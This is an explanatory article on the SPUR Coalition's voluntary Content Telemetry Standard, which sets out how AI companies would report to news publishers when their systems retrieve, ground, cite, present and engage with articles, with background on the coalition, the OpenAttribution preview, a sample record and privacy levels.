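# The SPUR Coalition's Content Telemetry Standard for AI use of news

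## What the standard is and why publishers want it

The Content Telemetry Standard is a common format in which AI companies can report to news publishers what their systems did with an article. The SPUR Coalition, a non-profit group of news publishers whose name stands for Standards for Publisher Usage Rights, released version 1.0 on the code-sharing site GitHub on 2 October 2026. Telemetry usually means measurements that a device sends back from a distance, and SPUR uses "content telemetry" to mean structured records of how an AI system used a publisher's content. A company that adopted the standard would send the publisher a record when its system fetched an article, loaded it into the material for an answer, or credited it in the answer. It would also send one when the article or a link to it appeared on the user's screen, and when the user did something with it, such as click.

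The standard is voluntary, and SPUR has no power to compel AI companies to adopt it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, found no indication in SPUR's announcement that any AI company had committed to it.

The publishers hope to learn whether, when and how AI systems use their work. Granger (2026) reported in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*, published on the day of the release, that news organisations have struggled to find this out. How much information they lack depends on how an AI system uses news.

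### Training and retrieval

Before anyone uses a language model, its developer trains it on a vast collection of documents, including news articles. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. The model keeps no index linking the sentences it writes to the articles it learned from, so even the developer can seldom tell afterwards what any one article contributed.

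An AI model learns nothing from training about events after its training stops, so an AI agent has to look up recent news while the user waits. An AI agent is a system that fetches material and answers or acts for a user, which includes any chatbot with web search. Suppose someone asks why a city's mayor has resigned. The agent turns the question into search queries, gets back a list of pages and fetches the text of some of them. This step is called retrieval. The agent then copies useful passages into the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes. This step is called grounding, and it is where an article begins to shape the answer. The model writes the answer, and the agent displays it, perhaps with links. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

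An AI agent may fetch an article and find nothing useful in it, or it may base an answer on the article without saying where the facts came from.

Both uses of news usually start with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds. A crawler gathering text to train next year's model can look much the same to a publisher as one fetching a page to answer a question someone has just asked, unless the operator gives the two crawlers different names. Publishers may feel very differently about the two uses. A proposal described in specification.website's *Content signals* would let a website accept or refuse search indexing, live use in AI answers and training separately, although the scheme is not yet a settled standard. A contract can also cover both uses. The New York Times' agreement with Amazon, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon display summaries and short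 excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa and train its models on the paper's content, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*.

SPUR's standard covers retrieval and what follows from it. None of its five types of record shows whether a newspaper's archive was used to train a model, or what an article contributed to the training. The standard therefore leaves out much of what publishers are suing over and a good part of their own complaint. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the SPUR Coalition objects to unpaid use of journalism for training and fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training on selected material) as well as for live grounding.

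### What a publisher can see today

A publisher's own evidence comes mostly from its web server's logs, which record the time of each request, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visiting program gives for itself. Many publishers also use a content delivery network (CDN), a chain of machines run by a firm such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which holds copies of the site closer to readers and keeps its own logs. Publishers can count visits from AI crawlers in these logs without help from the AI companies, as Alex Springer points out in *An open standard for AI content attribution*. Springer, now SPUR's technical lead, wrote that post for an earlier project called OpenAttribution. His claim that a publisher's systems already register every request from an AI bot seems too generous, since it holds only for bots the publisher can recognise and requests that reach the publisher.

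Many uses involve no such request. AI companies store copies of pages, called caches, and reuse them to answer later questions. Ulrike Langer, a journalist who writes a newsletter on AI in the media, gives the extreme case in which a system could use a story a thousand times from a copy it fetched once, and the publisher's log would show one visit, months old. Other companies get pages from a middleman and never visit the publisher's site themselves, so the publisher's log holds, at best, a trace of the middleman. Springer told the trade publication Digiday, in remarks that Abu-Fadel relays, that a developer can get the material quickly with free credits from scraping and grounding services such as Exa or Parallel, whereas negotiating permission takes far longer.

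Publishers know almost nothing about what happens to a page after it leaves their server. Retrieval is the only stage visible without the AI agent's cooperation, according to OpenAttribution's *Glossary*, part of the preview specification. Newspaper staff can ask a chatbot questions and look for the paper's name in the answers, but that gives them a sample, not totals. The site's visitor statistics show readers who click through from an answer, provided the link indicates where it came from, but not readers who get what they need from the answer and leave.

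Uncredited uses are the hardest for publishers to learn about. Suppose an AI agent grounded 1,000 answers in a newspaper's articles and credited the newspaper in 200 of them. The newspaper might infer something about those 200 from clicks, but it would have no way of knowing about the other 800. OpenAttribution proposed comparing the number of grounded answers with the number of citations to measure how much of a publisher's influence goes uncredited. Only the company that runs the agent can supply the number of grounded answers.

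This matters most when the two sides negotiate a price. David Buttle, a consultant who helps lead SPUR and is the main architect of its standard, was heavily involved in the Financial Times' licensing agreement with OpenAI. He told Langer that this and other early deals were not built around usage data. The AI company could measure which articles its systems fetched, how often and for what purpose, but the publisher signed without being able to measure any of this. Buttle thinks AI companies signed some of these contracts more to avoid being sued by publishers than to buy journalism.

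Buttle has an obvious interest in this account because he is promoting the remedy, and it is one participant's view of deals whose terms he did not lay out. It is still plausible, since a contract with a guaranteed sum can work without usage data, and a publisher with no data has little basis for asking for anything more precise. The gap in data has narrowed somewhat since those deals were signed. Springer acknowledged in the same Digiday interview that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each begun some form of usage reporting. But each company chooses what to report and in what form, so the figures a publisher gets from all three may not be comparable.

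### The lost search traffic

For about two decades, publishers put up with search engines copying their pages because the search engines sent readers back. AI answers weaken that exchange, since users can get the information without visiting the site. *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives the most recent broad figure, a 33% worldwide fall in visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 websites between November 2024 and November 2025. The figure comes from Chartbeat, an audience-measurement company, via a report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre.

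A fall of a third in one year is very large, but this before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of AI answers from changes in Google's ranking or in what people were searching for. It also ends in November 2025, so it misses a further full year of growth in the use of AI agents. And it counts lost visits rather than uses of articles. A site could lose visitors to answers that drew on its own reporting or on someone else's.

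Content telemetry would not bring those readers back, but it could show a publisher how often its work went into an answer that a user read without clicking further. In *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026), Buttle argues that publishers should count these uses, which take the place of visits, rather than how often crawlers copy an article, because the growing use of caches makes the number of copies a poor guide to how many readers were lost.

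### The coalition behind it

SPUR began with five British news organisations: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and Telegraph Media Group. Their chief executives and chairs announced it in an open letter to the heads of other media companies, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* reprints in full. They invited others to join and promised shared technical standards, easier licensing, and new tools to protect content where existing ones fall short.

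Accounts of the launch disagree on its date and on one of the founders. The SPUR Coalition's June statement, *SPUR welcomes 30 new members*, puts the public launch at the end of February 2026, which fits press reports from the time. An earlier SPUR text on the site of Mediahuis, a Belgian-based publisher, gives March, as does Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*. The most likely reason for the error is that the launch came in the last days of February and much of the coverage in the first week of March. Digiday also names The Times of London as a founder, as does the headline of Journalism UK's *BBC, FT, Guardian, Sky and The Times unite in SPUR coalition*. This is a mistake, since Anna Jones of the Telegraph signed the letter.

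SPUR's founders include the Telegraph and the Guardian, an unusual pairing because they compete for readers and sit at opposite ends of British politics. The Columbia Journalism Review's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026) treated their cooperation as a sign of how seriously the industry took the threat. Its writer discloses a seat on the Guardian Media Group's board. The article also raised the question of where an alliance of British publishers would leave the United States, home to every major AI company SPUR was targeting.

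SPUR describes itself as a non-profit project that its members pay for. The founders covered all the costs at first, with membership fees to follow. There are four classes of member, which Tobitt explains:

- Founding members pay the highest fees and sit on the board. The title does not require having been there at the start.
- Standard members are ordinary news publishers.
- Associate members pay a nominal fee, either because they are small or because they want to show support without a full commitment.
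- Affiliate members are trade bodies that represent publishers.

Each SPUR member makes its own deals with AI companies, and SPUR does not sell licences. Several members had signed deals before they joined, including the Guardian and the Financial Times, which both have agreements with OpenAI. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told an industry congress in Marseille in June that the founders could get deals on their own. He said SPUR was not arguing for collective licensing, which he thought would reduce what publishers could earn.

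At the congress, Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, asked what SPUR could add for a publisher like his, which already has contracts with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. He also thought that collective action can slow a company down and spread responsibility too thin. In the interview with Langer, Buttle replied that Le Monde should take the money, but that the AI companies would use its content whether it signed or not, and that the contract gave it "the illusion of control". This does not fully answer the objection, because a guaranteed payment is worth having even without control, and Le Monde could benefit from a common reporting format, if one is widely adopted, without paying SPUR's fees. A publisher with no deal and little chance of getting one has more reason to join, which may help to explain who joined next.

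Mediahuis became SPUR's sixth founding member in May (Tobitt, 2026, *Mediahuis joins ‘NATO for news’ AI licensing group SPUR*). At the Marseille congress on 3 June, SPUR announced 30 new members, including the French group CMA Media as a founding member and seven Canadian media organisations, and gave its total as 36. Only 18 of the names on that list are news publishers. The rest are trade bodies such as the European Publishers Council, each of which may represent many newspapers, so SPUR's membership figures are not counts of newspapers.

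On 9 July the Associated Press became SPUR's first American founding member. It earns most of its income from licensing news, so Langer saw its joining as a strong endorsement. In August SPUR told its members that almost 60 had joined and that it had held more than 150 meetings with publishers that might join, according to the Independent Media Association, a trade body that is itself a member. SPUR was still setting up the legal entity that would own its work.

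The New York Times, The Economist and the news agency Agence France-Presse joined SPUR on 12 October. Tobitt makes clear that they were among more than 40 new members, although The Straits Times' wording could suggest that the coalition they joined had some 40 publishers. SPUR now has more than 80 members across over 20 countries. Granger (2026) reported in *AI doesn't adhere to borders* that the new members ranged from The Atlantic to Blog Preston, an independent local site in the north of England. Adding more than 40 members to the almost 60 counted in August would make about 100, not 80. Adding the October group to the June total gives roughly 80, so SPUR probably counted some of the same members in both August and October.

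In November DMGT, the owner of the Daily Mail, joined SPUR's board alongside Mediahuis, the Associated Press and the five original founders (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). The coalition has been nicknamed the "NATO of news". Much of what the public knows about it comes from publications with a stake in the outcome. Press Gazette, the trade title for which Tobitt writes, has covered SPUR closely and became an associate member in October.

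### From OpenAttribution to version 1.0

The technical design began with Springer's OpenAttribution, a separate non-profit that set out to track how AI systems use any commercial web content, including product pages and shop reviews as well as articles. Its launch post already lists five events: retrieval, grounding, citation, display and engagement. Its first backers came largely from affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something. They included Awin, CJ and Rakuten Advertising, which connect shops with such websites.

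Affiliate marketing depends on being able to show which website sent the customer. If an AI agent reads a review, recommends the product and sends the user straight to the shop, the reviewer gets no commission and may never learn that the review played a part. A publisher whose reporting is used in an AI answer is in a similar position, except that there is no sale. A design for one problem could therefore work for the other.

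OpenAttribution's *Changelog* lists the specification as a version 0.1 preview in the spring of 2026, with a warning that later changes might break software built on it. The preview documents describe a common format and separate sets of additional rules, called profiles, for particular uses. Springer maintains the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* for publishers, and OpenAttribution has a commerce profile for shopping and click tracking. It is fairly clear that the SPUR profile derives from OpenAttribution's specification, because they share a format, events and an author.

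OpenAttribution promised that no single company would control its specification, and it planned a steering committee of publishers, brands, AI platforms and measurement firms. Springer wrote at the launch that the standard had to be neutral to work. But version 1.0 came out under the name of SPUR, whose board consists of news publishers. AI companies would be adopting a format that belongs to the publishers who want to charge them, and SPUR will have to persuade them that the format is fair to both sides.

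SPUR published the draft for comment on 12 June. *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content* (Tobitt, 2026) gave 10 July as the closing date, which SPUR later extended to 24 July. Springer said he wanted people to criticise the draft "before anything hardens", and he opened the consultation to AI developers as well as publishers. SPUR also held a feedback session in London, which Microsoft and Fastly attended. Springer told Digiday in October that OpenAI was aware of the draft but did not comment on it.

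In August, SPUR told its members that the comments had led to stronger privacy protections and to reporting that depends less on any one supplier's products. It expected to issue a new version within the month, but version 1.0 came out on 2 October. According to Abu-Fadel, one of the main changes from the draft is that the standard now covers images, video and audio as well as text. It is also easier to combine with C2PA, a standard for attaching a verifiable record of origin to a media file. Version 1.0 keeps the draft's five events but renames "displayed" to "presented".

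## Deciding what counts as use: the five reported events

A publisher and an AI company could look at the same activity and reach very different totals, depending on what they count as a use. SPUR's standard has five events rather than a single measure. Each event records one thing that happened to one article, from an AI system fetching it to a user responding to it. The two sides can then decide which events should affect the price.

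Most of the finer detail about the events comes from OpenAttribution's version 0.1 preview, and SPUR may have changed some of it in version 1.0.

### Retrieved

A retrieved event means an AI system, or a service acting for it, has fetched an article. OpenAttribution's *Agent integration*, a preview guide for AI developers, asks them to report every page their agent reads, whether or not the agent then uses it.

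Several parties can observe a retrieval, and OpenAttribution's *Reporting paths* describes what each of them could report in the preview:

- The publisher's own web server or CDN can report which AI bot came and which page it took.
- A content marketplace, which supplies licensed articles to AI companies, can report which articles it handed over and on what licence terms.
- The AI agent can report its own fetches, and only the agent can follow the article any further.

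Two or three of them may report the same fetch. In the preview they can attach a shared code to their reports so that the fetch counts only once.

Retrievals show a publisher which of its articles AI systems fetch, but little about what happens to them afterward. OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* gives the example of an agent that fetches 30 articles, all of which would count as retrieved, but loads only three into the model's context.

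### Grounded

A grounded event means the agent has loaded the article into the model's context. In OpenAttribution's example, three articles reach this stage. Only the company that runs the agent can observe this, because the loading happens inside its software. A sample record in the preview shows how much text was loaded, 4,200 tokens (word fragments), or about 3,000 English words, and whether the agent took it from a cache.

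Descriptions of version 1.0 differ on what "grounded" means. According to Abu-Fadel, content is grounded once it enters the context. SPUR's announcement, quoted in *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026), explains the word as "used as the underlying evidence or reference for an AI answer". This wording is stricter, since an article can enter the context and contribute nothing. The looser meaning is probably the one AI companies could report in practice, because their software can log exactly what text it passes to the model, but working out which parts the model relied on is much harder.

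Academic publishing has defined use differently. COUNTER sets the rules that libraries and publishers follow when they count the use of online journals. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable and Trustworthy* (2026), a report on a workshop in Cambridge, COUNTER has so far concentrated on "meaningful use", which covers content that goes into the final answer but not content that the system only retrieved or considered.

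None of SPUR's events matches that definition. Grounded events include articles that contributed nothing to the answer, and cited events leave out articles whose facts appear in the answer without credit. A publisher would have to infer its uncredited uses from the difference between the two counts, which also includes articles the model didn't use. The 800 uncredited answers in the earlier example could therefore include many that used nothing from the newspaper.

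### Cited

A cited event means the answer refers explicitly to the article. Digiday describes the draft version as the AI crediting the content or linking back to it. Anyone who reads the answer can see the credit, but the publisher doesn't see the conversation, so it relies on the agent to report it.

The preview was inconsistent about grounding. *Agent integration* tells developers to report a citation when the agent "used the content in its response", and it omits grounding. Under that wording, an uncredited paraphrase would count as a citation, so a publisher could no longer look for uncredited use by comparing grounding and citation counts. OpenAttribution's *Specifications* also omits grounding from its list of core events. These pages were probably simplified or out of date, because the OpenAttribution glossary distinguishes grounding from citation and, by Tobitt's account, so did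 the draft that SPUR published in June. Still, an AI developer who followed the guide's advice to start with retrieval and citation would not report grounding, the one event that reveals uncredited use.

An agent can add several details to a citation report in the preview:

- **Type of citation:** a direct quote, a paraphrase, a reference or a contradiction.
- **Length of the excerpt:** the number of tokens, the number of characters, or both.
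- **Position in the answer:** primary, supporting or mentioned.

In OpenAttribution's samples, an agent loads a 4,200-token article and then reports a paraphrase in the primary position, with an excerpt of 85 tokens, about 2% of the article. These details are useful to a publisher because an answer built around its investigation is worth more to it than a passing mention at the end, and a long direct quote may do more to replace a visit than a short reference. The citation type matters too, because an answer that names an article to dispute it also produces a citation, which a publisher looking only at the total would count as a credit.

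All of these details are optional. The guide requires only one detail about the article, its web address, so an AI company could report thousands of citations without telling the publisher how prominent they were. The guide also gives no rule for choosing among the three position labels. One company might call an article "supporting" where another would call it "mentioned", which would weaken the comparisons that a common format should make possible.

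### Presented and engaged

A presented event means the agent has shown the user the content or a reference to it. The preview, which uses the old name "displayed", gives the examples of a card, a sidebar, a list of sources and a link within the answer. Again, only the agent can report this event, and the preview makes it optional because some agents have nowhere to display anything.

Accounts of the draft disagree on how much the user has to see. Langer describes the event as the user seeing an excerpt, and Digiday as the answer showing parts of the content, while Tobitt includes a reference on its own. The difference could be large because AI answers often show links with no text from the articles. Tobitt also describes the event as the user "actually seeing" the content, which most agents could not confirm. An agent can record that it put a link at the bottom of an answer, but the user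 may not have read that far.

Citation and presentation usually occur together, but either can occur alone. If an agent writes a report with full references and passes it to another program, the sources are cited but not presented, because no user sees the report. An agent can also present stories without citing them, for example in a panel of related stories that the answer never mentions.

An engaged event means that the user has acted on what the agent showed. The preview has four kinds:

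- clicking a link to the source
- expanding a preview of it
- copying the cited text
- sharing the answer or a particular citation

Digiday adds time spent reading, and Tobitt adds directing an AI agent to act. These actions are worth very different amounts to a publisher. A click brings a reader who may see an advertisement or subscribe, while someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot may never visit the site. A total of engaged events would therefore mean little without a breakdown by type.

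Langer says no independent party observes the four events after retrieval. This is slightly too strong for clicks, since a reader who clicks arrives at the publisher's site and can show up in its visitor statistics. The publisher has no such evidence of copying, expanding or sharing.

### One question, four publishers

Suppose a user asks an AI agent why a city's mayor has resigned, and the agent gathers six articles. The local paper supplies an investigation into a building contract and a report of the resignation. A national paper supplies a news story and an old profile of the mayor. A broadcaster and a news agency supply one short report each. The agent already holds a copy of the broadcaster's report from an hour earlier, so it fetches only the other five from the publishers' sites.

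The agent loads four articles into the context: the local paper's two articles, the national paper's news story and the broadcaster's report. The answer credits and links to the national paper and the broadcaster, and the user clicks the national paper's link.

The table shows what each publisher would learn if the agent reported all five events and counted the cached copy as a retrieval. The last column applies if each publisher recognises the bot's visits and can tell where the click came from.

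| Publisher | Retrieved | Grounded | Cited | Presented | Engaged | Its own logs and visitor statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Two bot visits |
| National paper | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two bot visits and one reader |
| Broadcaster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| News agency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One bot visit |
| All four | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Five bot visits and one reader |

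The local paper has the most to gain from the reports. Its logs show two bot visits, just as the national paper's do, and it cannot tell from them that the agent loaded both of its articles and credited neither. The broadcaster's logs are empty, although it was one of only two sources that the user saw. The news agency might assume from its bot visit that the agent had used its report, when the agent had left it out. The national paper would learn which of its two articles the agent had loaded, but it already knew about the click.

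The agency could draw its conclusion only if it knew that this agent reports grounding. The preview allows an emitter to report only retrievals, and in that case a missing grounded event would not show whether grounding occurred.

Even complete reports would give each publisher only partial information. In the preview, a publisher can look up events only for its own websites, according to OpenAttribution's API reference. The local paper would know that the agent loaded two of its articles, but not whether the agent loaded four articles in total or forty. The paper would surely want to know its share of the material before naming a price.

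### Hard cases

**An article that the model ignores.** Suppose the model made no use of the local paper's report of the resignation because the national paper's story gave the same facts. If grounding means loading, the local paper still gets two grounded events. OpenAttribution's claim that grounding captures "what actually influenced the response" is therefore too strong. Comparing the article with the answer wouldn't be enough to correct the count, because an article may have confirmed a date, or led the model to drop a false rumour, without leaving any words or facts of its own in the answer. Counting everything the agent loaded is crude, but an AI company can do it without having to judge what the model was doing.

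OpenAttribution accounts for cached copies through grounded events. In the preview, an agent reports one for every session (in effect, every conversation) that a cached article influences, even if the agent fetched it days ago. If an agent fetched an article once and used it in 1,000 conversations, it would report 1,000 grounded events.

The number of retrieved events is less certain. Langer writes that SPUR's draft counts cached copies as well as fresh fetches, which would make 1,000 events. OpenAttribution's API reference describes the event as "Content fetched from source", which would make only one. Two AI companies following different readings could therefore report retrieval totals that differ a thousandfold for identical activity, so grounded events look like the safer basis for comparison.

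Grounded events have a smaller problem of the same kind, though. The sample grounded record in the preview has the scope "session", which suggests that one event can cover a whole conversation. If the agent loads an article once and the user asks ten questions about it, the publisher may see only one grounded event.

Suppose the agent never finds the local paper's investigation and reads only the national paper's rewrite. Reports are routed by web address, so the national paper would receive all of them and the local paper none, although the local paper's journalists found the facts. Even if the answer said that the local paper broke the story, this might not change, since the agent fetched nothing from the local paper's site. News agencies face a similar problem whenever clients republish their stories. The preview does let a report carry a permanent identifier as well as the web address,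 but the examples it gives are codes for academic papers and books.

The five events in version 1.0 do not cover training. When a model answers from what it learned in training, the agent has no fetch to report. The events listed in the announcement that Sweeting quotes all concern an agent's handling of particular content, even though the announcement's reference to "AI agents and model builders" recording how they use media content might seem to include training.

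In OpenAttribution's preview, the closest thing to a training report is an optional field where the developer of an AI agent can describe the origin of its training data. The field is in a separate file that identifies the agent. A developer could use it to declare its sources in general terms, but that would not give a publisher a count of its articles.

Training can still affect the figures. A publisher's server can report a visit from any AI bot it recognises, so the retrieved events may include visits from crawlers collecting text for training. An answer can also combine what the model learned in training with what it retrieved. For example, a model may have learned in training when the mayor took office and repeat the date while working from an article that mentions it. The article then counts as grounded, whether or not the model needed it for that fact.

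### What changed in version 1.0

The standard expands the simple support for images, video and audio in OpenAttribution's preview. In the preview, an agent could label what it retrieved or cited as text, image, video or audio, and a retrieved item without a label counted as text. Fuller support matters to SPUR members such as the BBC and the Associated Press, which produce a lot of film and photography. It probably also explains why SPUR renamed "displayed" as "presented", since a voice assistant can play a clip from a news bulletin without displaying anything.

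Counting media requires choosing a unit. An AI agent might use only a chart from a long article, and a report that gave only the page's address would not distinguish this from use of the text. Academic publishers have the same problem. COUNTER's basic unit is the article or chapter, and The Scholarly Kitchen describes a need to count the components within it as well.

Version 1.0 is also easier to combine with systems that record where content came from, such as C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). A C2PA record shows how a media file has changed since its creator made it. *AI Systems Provenance Fundamental Building Knowledge Trust and Assessment* (2026), from NISO, an American body that sets standards for libraries and publishers, compares this to a chain of custody. Content telemetry would add a record of what an AI system later did with the file.

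The combination could help with photographs that have spread to other websites. If the C2PA record is still attached, an agent that finds a picture on someone else's page could in principle use the file itself to identify the agency that took it. But people and software often strip these records when they copy a file. The combination would not help the local paper whose story was rewritten, because the rewrite is a new text with no record linking it to the original investigation.

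## Sending the reports: what an AI company has to build

An AI company already holds most of what publishers want to know. To report it, the company would have to record the five events in the common format, find out where each publisher wants its records sent, and send them there. OpenAttribution's preview sets out a procedure for this.

### From a question to a set of records

An AI company first has to register with the service that will receive its reports. OpenAttribution reviews each company's application and then issues an API key, a secret code that the company attaches to its reports to show who sent them.

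Suppose again that a user asks why a city's mayor has resigned, and the agent gathers six articles from four publishers. For each publisher, the agent looks for a manifest, a small file on the publisher's website. The manifest gives the endpoint, which is the web address for reports. Manifests rarely change, so OpenAttribution advises developers to keep a copy for at least an hour. An agent that reads hundreds of pages from one newspaper in that time has to look up the manifest only once.

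The preview documents give different names for the file. It is "openattribution" in OpenAttribution's *The .well-known file*, "openattribution.json" in the glossary and "content-telemetry.json" in the SPUR profile. An agent that looked for the wrong name would not find the file and might send no reports, even though the publisher had asked for them.

The agent then opens a session, which groups the records from one conversation. It sends a short message to the endpoint and gets back a session ID. The message can optionally include whether a person or another agent started the conversation, and the IDs of related earlier sessions. Because each endpoint issues its own session IDs, an agent reporting to four publishers at four endpoints would probably have to open four sessions for one question. If one service received the reports for all four publishers, the agent would need only one session.

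When the agent fetches an article, it can attach a correlation ID, a long random code that it creates for that one fetch. The agent sends the code in a header, a line of information that accompanies the page request. The publisher's server or CDN can copy the code into its report of the visit. If two reports have the same correlation ID and the same web address, OpenAttribution treats them as two records of the same retrieval. The code contains nothing about the user. The agent can leave it out, but then the two reports can't be matched this way.

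The agent next writes a record of the fetch. For the local paper's investigation into the building contract, the record would look like this in the preview's format:

```json
{
  "session_id": "7c9e6679-7425-40de-944b-e07fc1f90ae7",
  "id": "3f2b8c1e-5a47-4d0b-9c66-1e8a7d20b9f4",
  "type": "content_retrieved",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-11T10:00:01Z",
  "source_role": "agent",
  "content_url": "https://localpaper.example/mayor-contract",
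  "content_telemetry_id": "550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000",
  "data": { "media_type": "text" }
}
```

- `session_id` identifies the conversation.
- `id` identifies this record, so that the endpoint can recognise a second copy of it.
- `type` is the event, in this case a retrieval.
- `timestamp` is the date and time of the event, to the second. The Z stands for Universal Time.
- `source_role` tells the publisher who observed the event. The other possible values are "origin" for the publisher's own server, "edge" for a CDN and "index" for a content marketplace.
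- `content_url` is the article's web address, which determines which publisher can see the record.
- `content_telemetry_id` is the correlation ID.
- `data` holds details that depend on the event, in this case that the agent fetched text.

This record doesn't include the user's name or the wording of the question. Anything the AI company shares about the conversation goes in the session's own data.

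An agent that reported all five events would create 15 records for this question. The preview also has records for the start and end of each conversation turn, which would bring the total to 17. The agent can send each record as the event happens, put several in one message, or upload the whole session after the conversation ends. OpenAttribution recommends the single upload to developers who already process their data in batches, because it is simpler.

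Finally, the agent closes the session and can add an outcome. The preview's three outcomes are "conversion" (the user bought something or signed up), "browse" (the user read the answer and did nothing more) and "abandonment" (the user left partway through). They suit affiliate marketing better than news, although a newspaper could count a new subscription as a conversion.

It is often unclear when a conversation with a chatbot has ended, because the user may leave the window open and return the next day. OpenAttribution's guide for AI developers doesn't specify how long an agent should wait before closing a session, so two companies could divide the same conversation differently. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of conventions for monitoring software, is more definite. Under its *Semantic conventions for session*, a session typically ends after a period of inactivity or at a time limit. The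 software then starts a new session and can include the old session's ID to link the two.

The user might also click the national paper's link after the agent has closed the session. To handle this, OpenAttribution has the agent add a code called a click token to outgoing links. The token stays valid for 90 days. The site the user reaches can report the click with this token, and the endpoint uses it to find the right session, as OpenAttribution's *Affiliate and ad networks* explains.

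### Choosing how much to report

A company does not have to report all five events. OpenAttribution defines three conformance levels in the preview:

- **Retrieval:** the emitter reports only that someone fetched the content. It needs no session, so a CDN or marketplace that never sees the conversation can work at this level.
- **Grounding:** the emitter also reports which articles the agent loaded into the context.
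- **Attribution:** the emitter reports the full session, from retrieval through citation and engagement to the outcome.

For the retrieval level, an AI company has to record each page its software downloads. For the grounding level, it must also record data at the point where the software assembles the context. The attribution level takes more work, because the company must also find the citations in the finished answer and add code to its app or website that detects what the user clicks, copies or shares.

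A small developer can get much of this from ready-made code. OpenAttribution published a toolkit for JavaScript, a common programming language, with a function that finds the links in an answer and reports them as citations. The function would miss a credit without a link, such as "according to the local paper". The sample code for a chat agent also labels every citation a "reference" in a "supporting" position, however the answer uses the source. A developer who copied this sample would send publishers the same seemingly informative labels for every article.

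Each emitter chooses its own level. In May, OpenAttribution clarified that the level is informational and removed it from publishers' manifests. A publisher therefore can't ask for grounding reports in its manifest, but it can in a licence.

A company that followed OpenAttribution's advice to start with retrieval and citation would fall between the first two levels, and a publisher might wrongly assume it reported no citations.

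### What SPUR means by "Compliant"

OpenAttribution's format leaves an AI company a lot of choice. The SPUR Coalition's profile of it, the SPUR profile, narrows that choice by adding requirements without changing the format. The preview of the profile has a single tier, "Compliant", with four requirements. The company must be a conforming emitter at any level, deliver individual events, deliver them in real time, and send them to an endpoint that the publisher designates.

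An AI company could offer publishers a monthly total instead. It would count the uses of each publisher's articles recorded in its own logs, remove obvious errors, and send a spreadsheet or post the figures on its own website. This would cost less than meeting SPUR's requirements, and the last three requirements account for most of the difference.

A company can be "Compliant" at any conformance level, even if it reports only retrievals. Publishers would still learn something new from those reports if they included articles that the agent took from a cache or a middleman. But the reports would leave out grounding and citation, which are much of the reason the standard exists. A monthly total of grounded answers would not comply, though it might be more useful to a publisher than a real-time feed of retrievals.

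Event-level delivery means sending the 15 records from the mayor question instead of adding 15 to running totals. A company that answered 100 million such questions a day would send 1.5 billion records. At roughly 400 bytes each, that is about 600 gigabytes a day, which is manageable for a company of that size. The company may worry more about what the records disclose. A large publisher could use them to work out which subjects people ask the agent about, at what times of day, and how quickly its use is growing. The company's lawyers would also have to consider what each record might reveal about a user, which is a much smaller problem with monthly totals.

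Tobitt describes real-time delivery as sharing the events as they happen. The AI company would have to run the reporting system alongside its live product and keep it working when an endpoint fails. It would also be unable to remove test traffic and repeated records before the publisher sees them. The format allows a company to upload a whole session afterwards, which seems to conflict with this requirement, at least for long conversations. SPUR's summary of the profile gives no maximum delay, so an AI company can't tell from it whether a ten-minute wait would count as real time.

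This is the hardest of the four requirements to justify. An editor might like to see within minutes that AI agents are using a breaking story, but a publisher negotiating an annual price could work just as well with records that arrive overnight.

The profile lets the publisher designate the endpoint, so the AI company would have to send records to an address the publisher chose. The company would have less control than it does with a monthly total on its own website, where it decides who sees the figures and how long they stay up. If thousands of publishers ran their own endpoints, the company would also have to handle thousands of systems of varying reliability. OpenAttribution's *Platforms* confirms that publishers may run their own endpoints and that other organisations may run competing services.

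SPUR expects agents to send their reports through a telemetry consumer, a service that receives reports for many publishers and shows each publisher only its own. This should keep the number of connections down. Sweeting says SPUR is also developing tools to make adoption easier for AI companies. The tools could reduce the programming work but would do little about a company's reluctance to disclose the data. SPUR plans pilots with technology and AI companies, though Abu-Fadel reports that it has not named them. The pilots should give a better idea of the real costs.

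### What the reports reveal about a user

People ask AI agents about their health, debts and marriages, and the answers often draw on newspaper articles. The preview has four privacy levels, which set how much an emitter discloses about the question and the answer. Suppose someone writes, "I have HIV. Do I have to tell my employer?", and the agent uses a newspaper's guide to the subject. The table shows what the AI company might send at each level.

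| Privacy level | What it covers | For this question |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The text of the question and the answer | "I have HIV. Do I have to tell my employer?", followed by the whole answer |
| Summary | A description in other words | "User asks about telling an employer about a medical condition" |
| Intent | A category | "Legal information" |
| Minimal | Only which content the agent used and how many tokens | No description of the question |

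The event records contain the article's web address, so the newspaper would receive it at every level. If the address ends in "hiv-telling-your-employer", even the minimal level discloses the medical condition, which is in neither the category nor the summary. This problem would be common because newspapers usually put headline words in the address.

Reports at the full privacy level can contain personal information, because people type their names, addresses and diagnoses into chatbots. OpenAttribution's list of specifications nonetheless describes the privacy levels as "No PII", meaning no personally identifiable information. According to OpenAttribution's *Service privacy policy* (2026), the specification discourages personal information, and a field for describing the user accepts only coded identifiers and group labels. But the policy acknowledges that OpenAttribution cannot fully control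 what other companies put in free-form fields.

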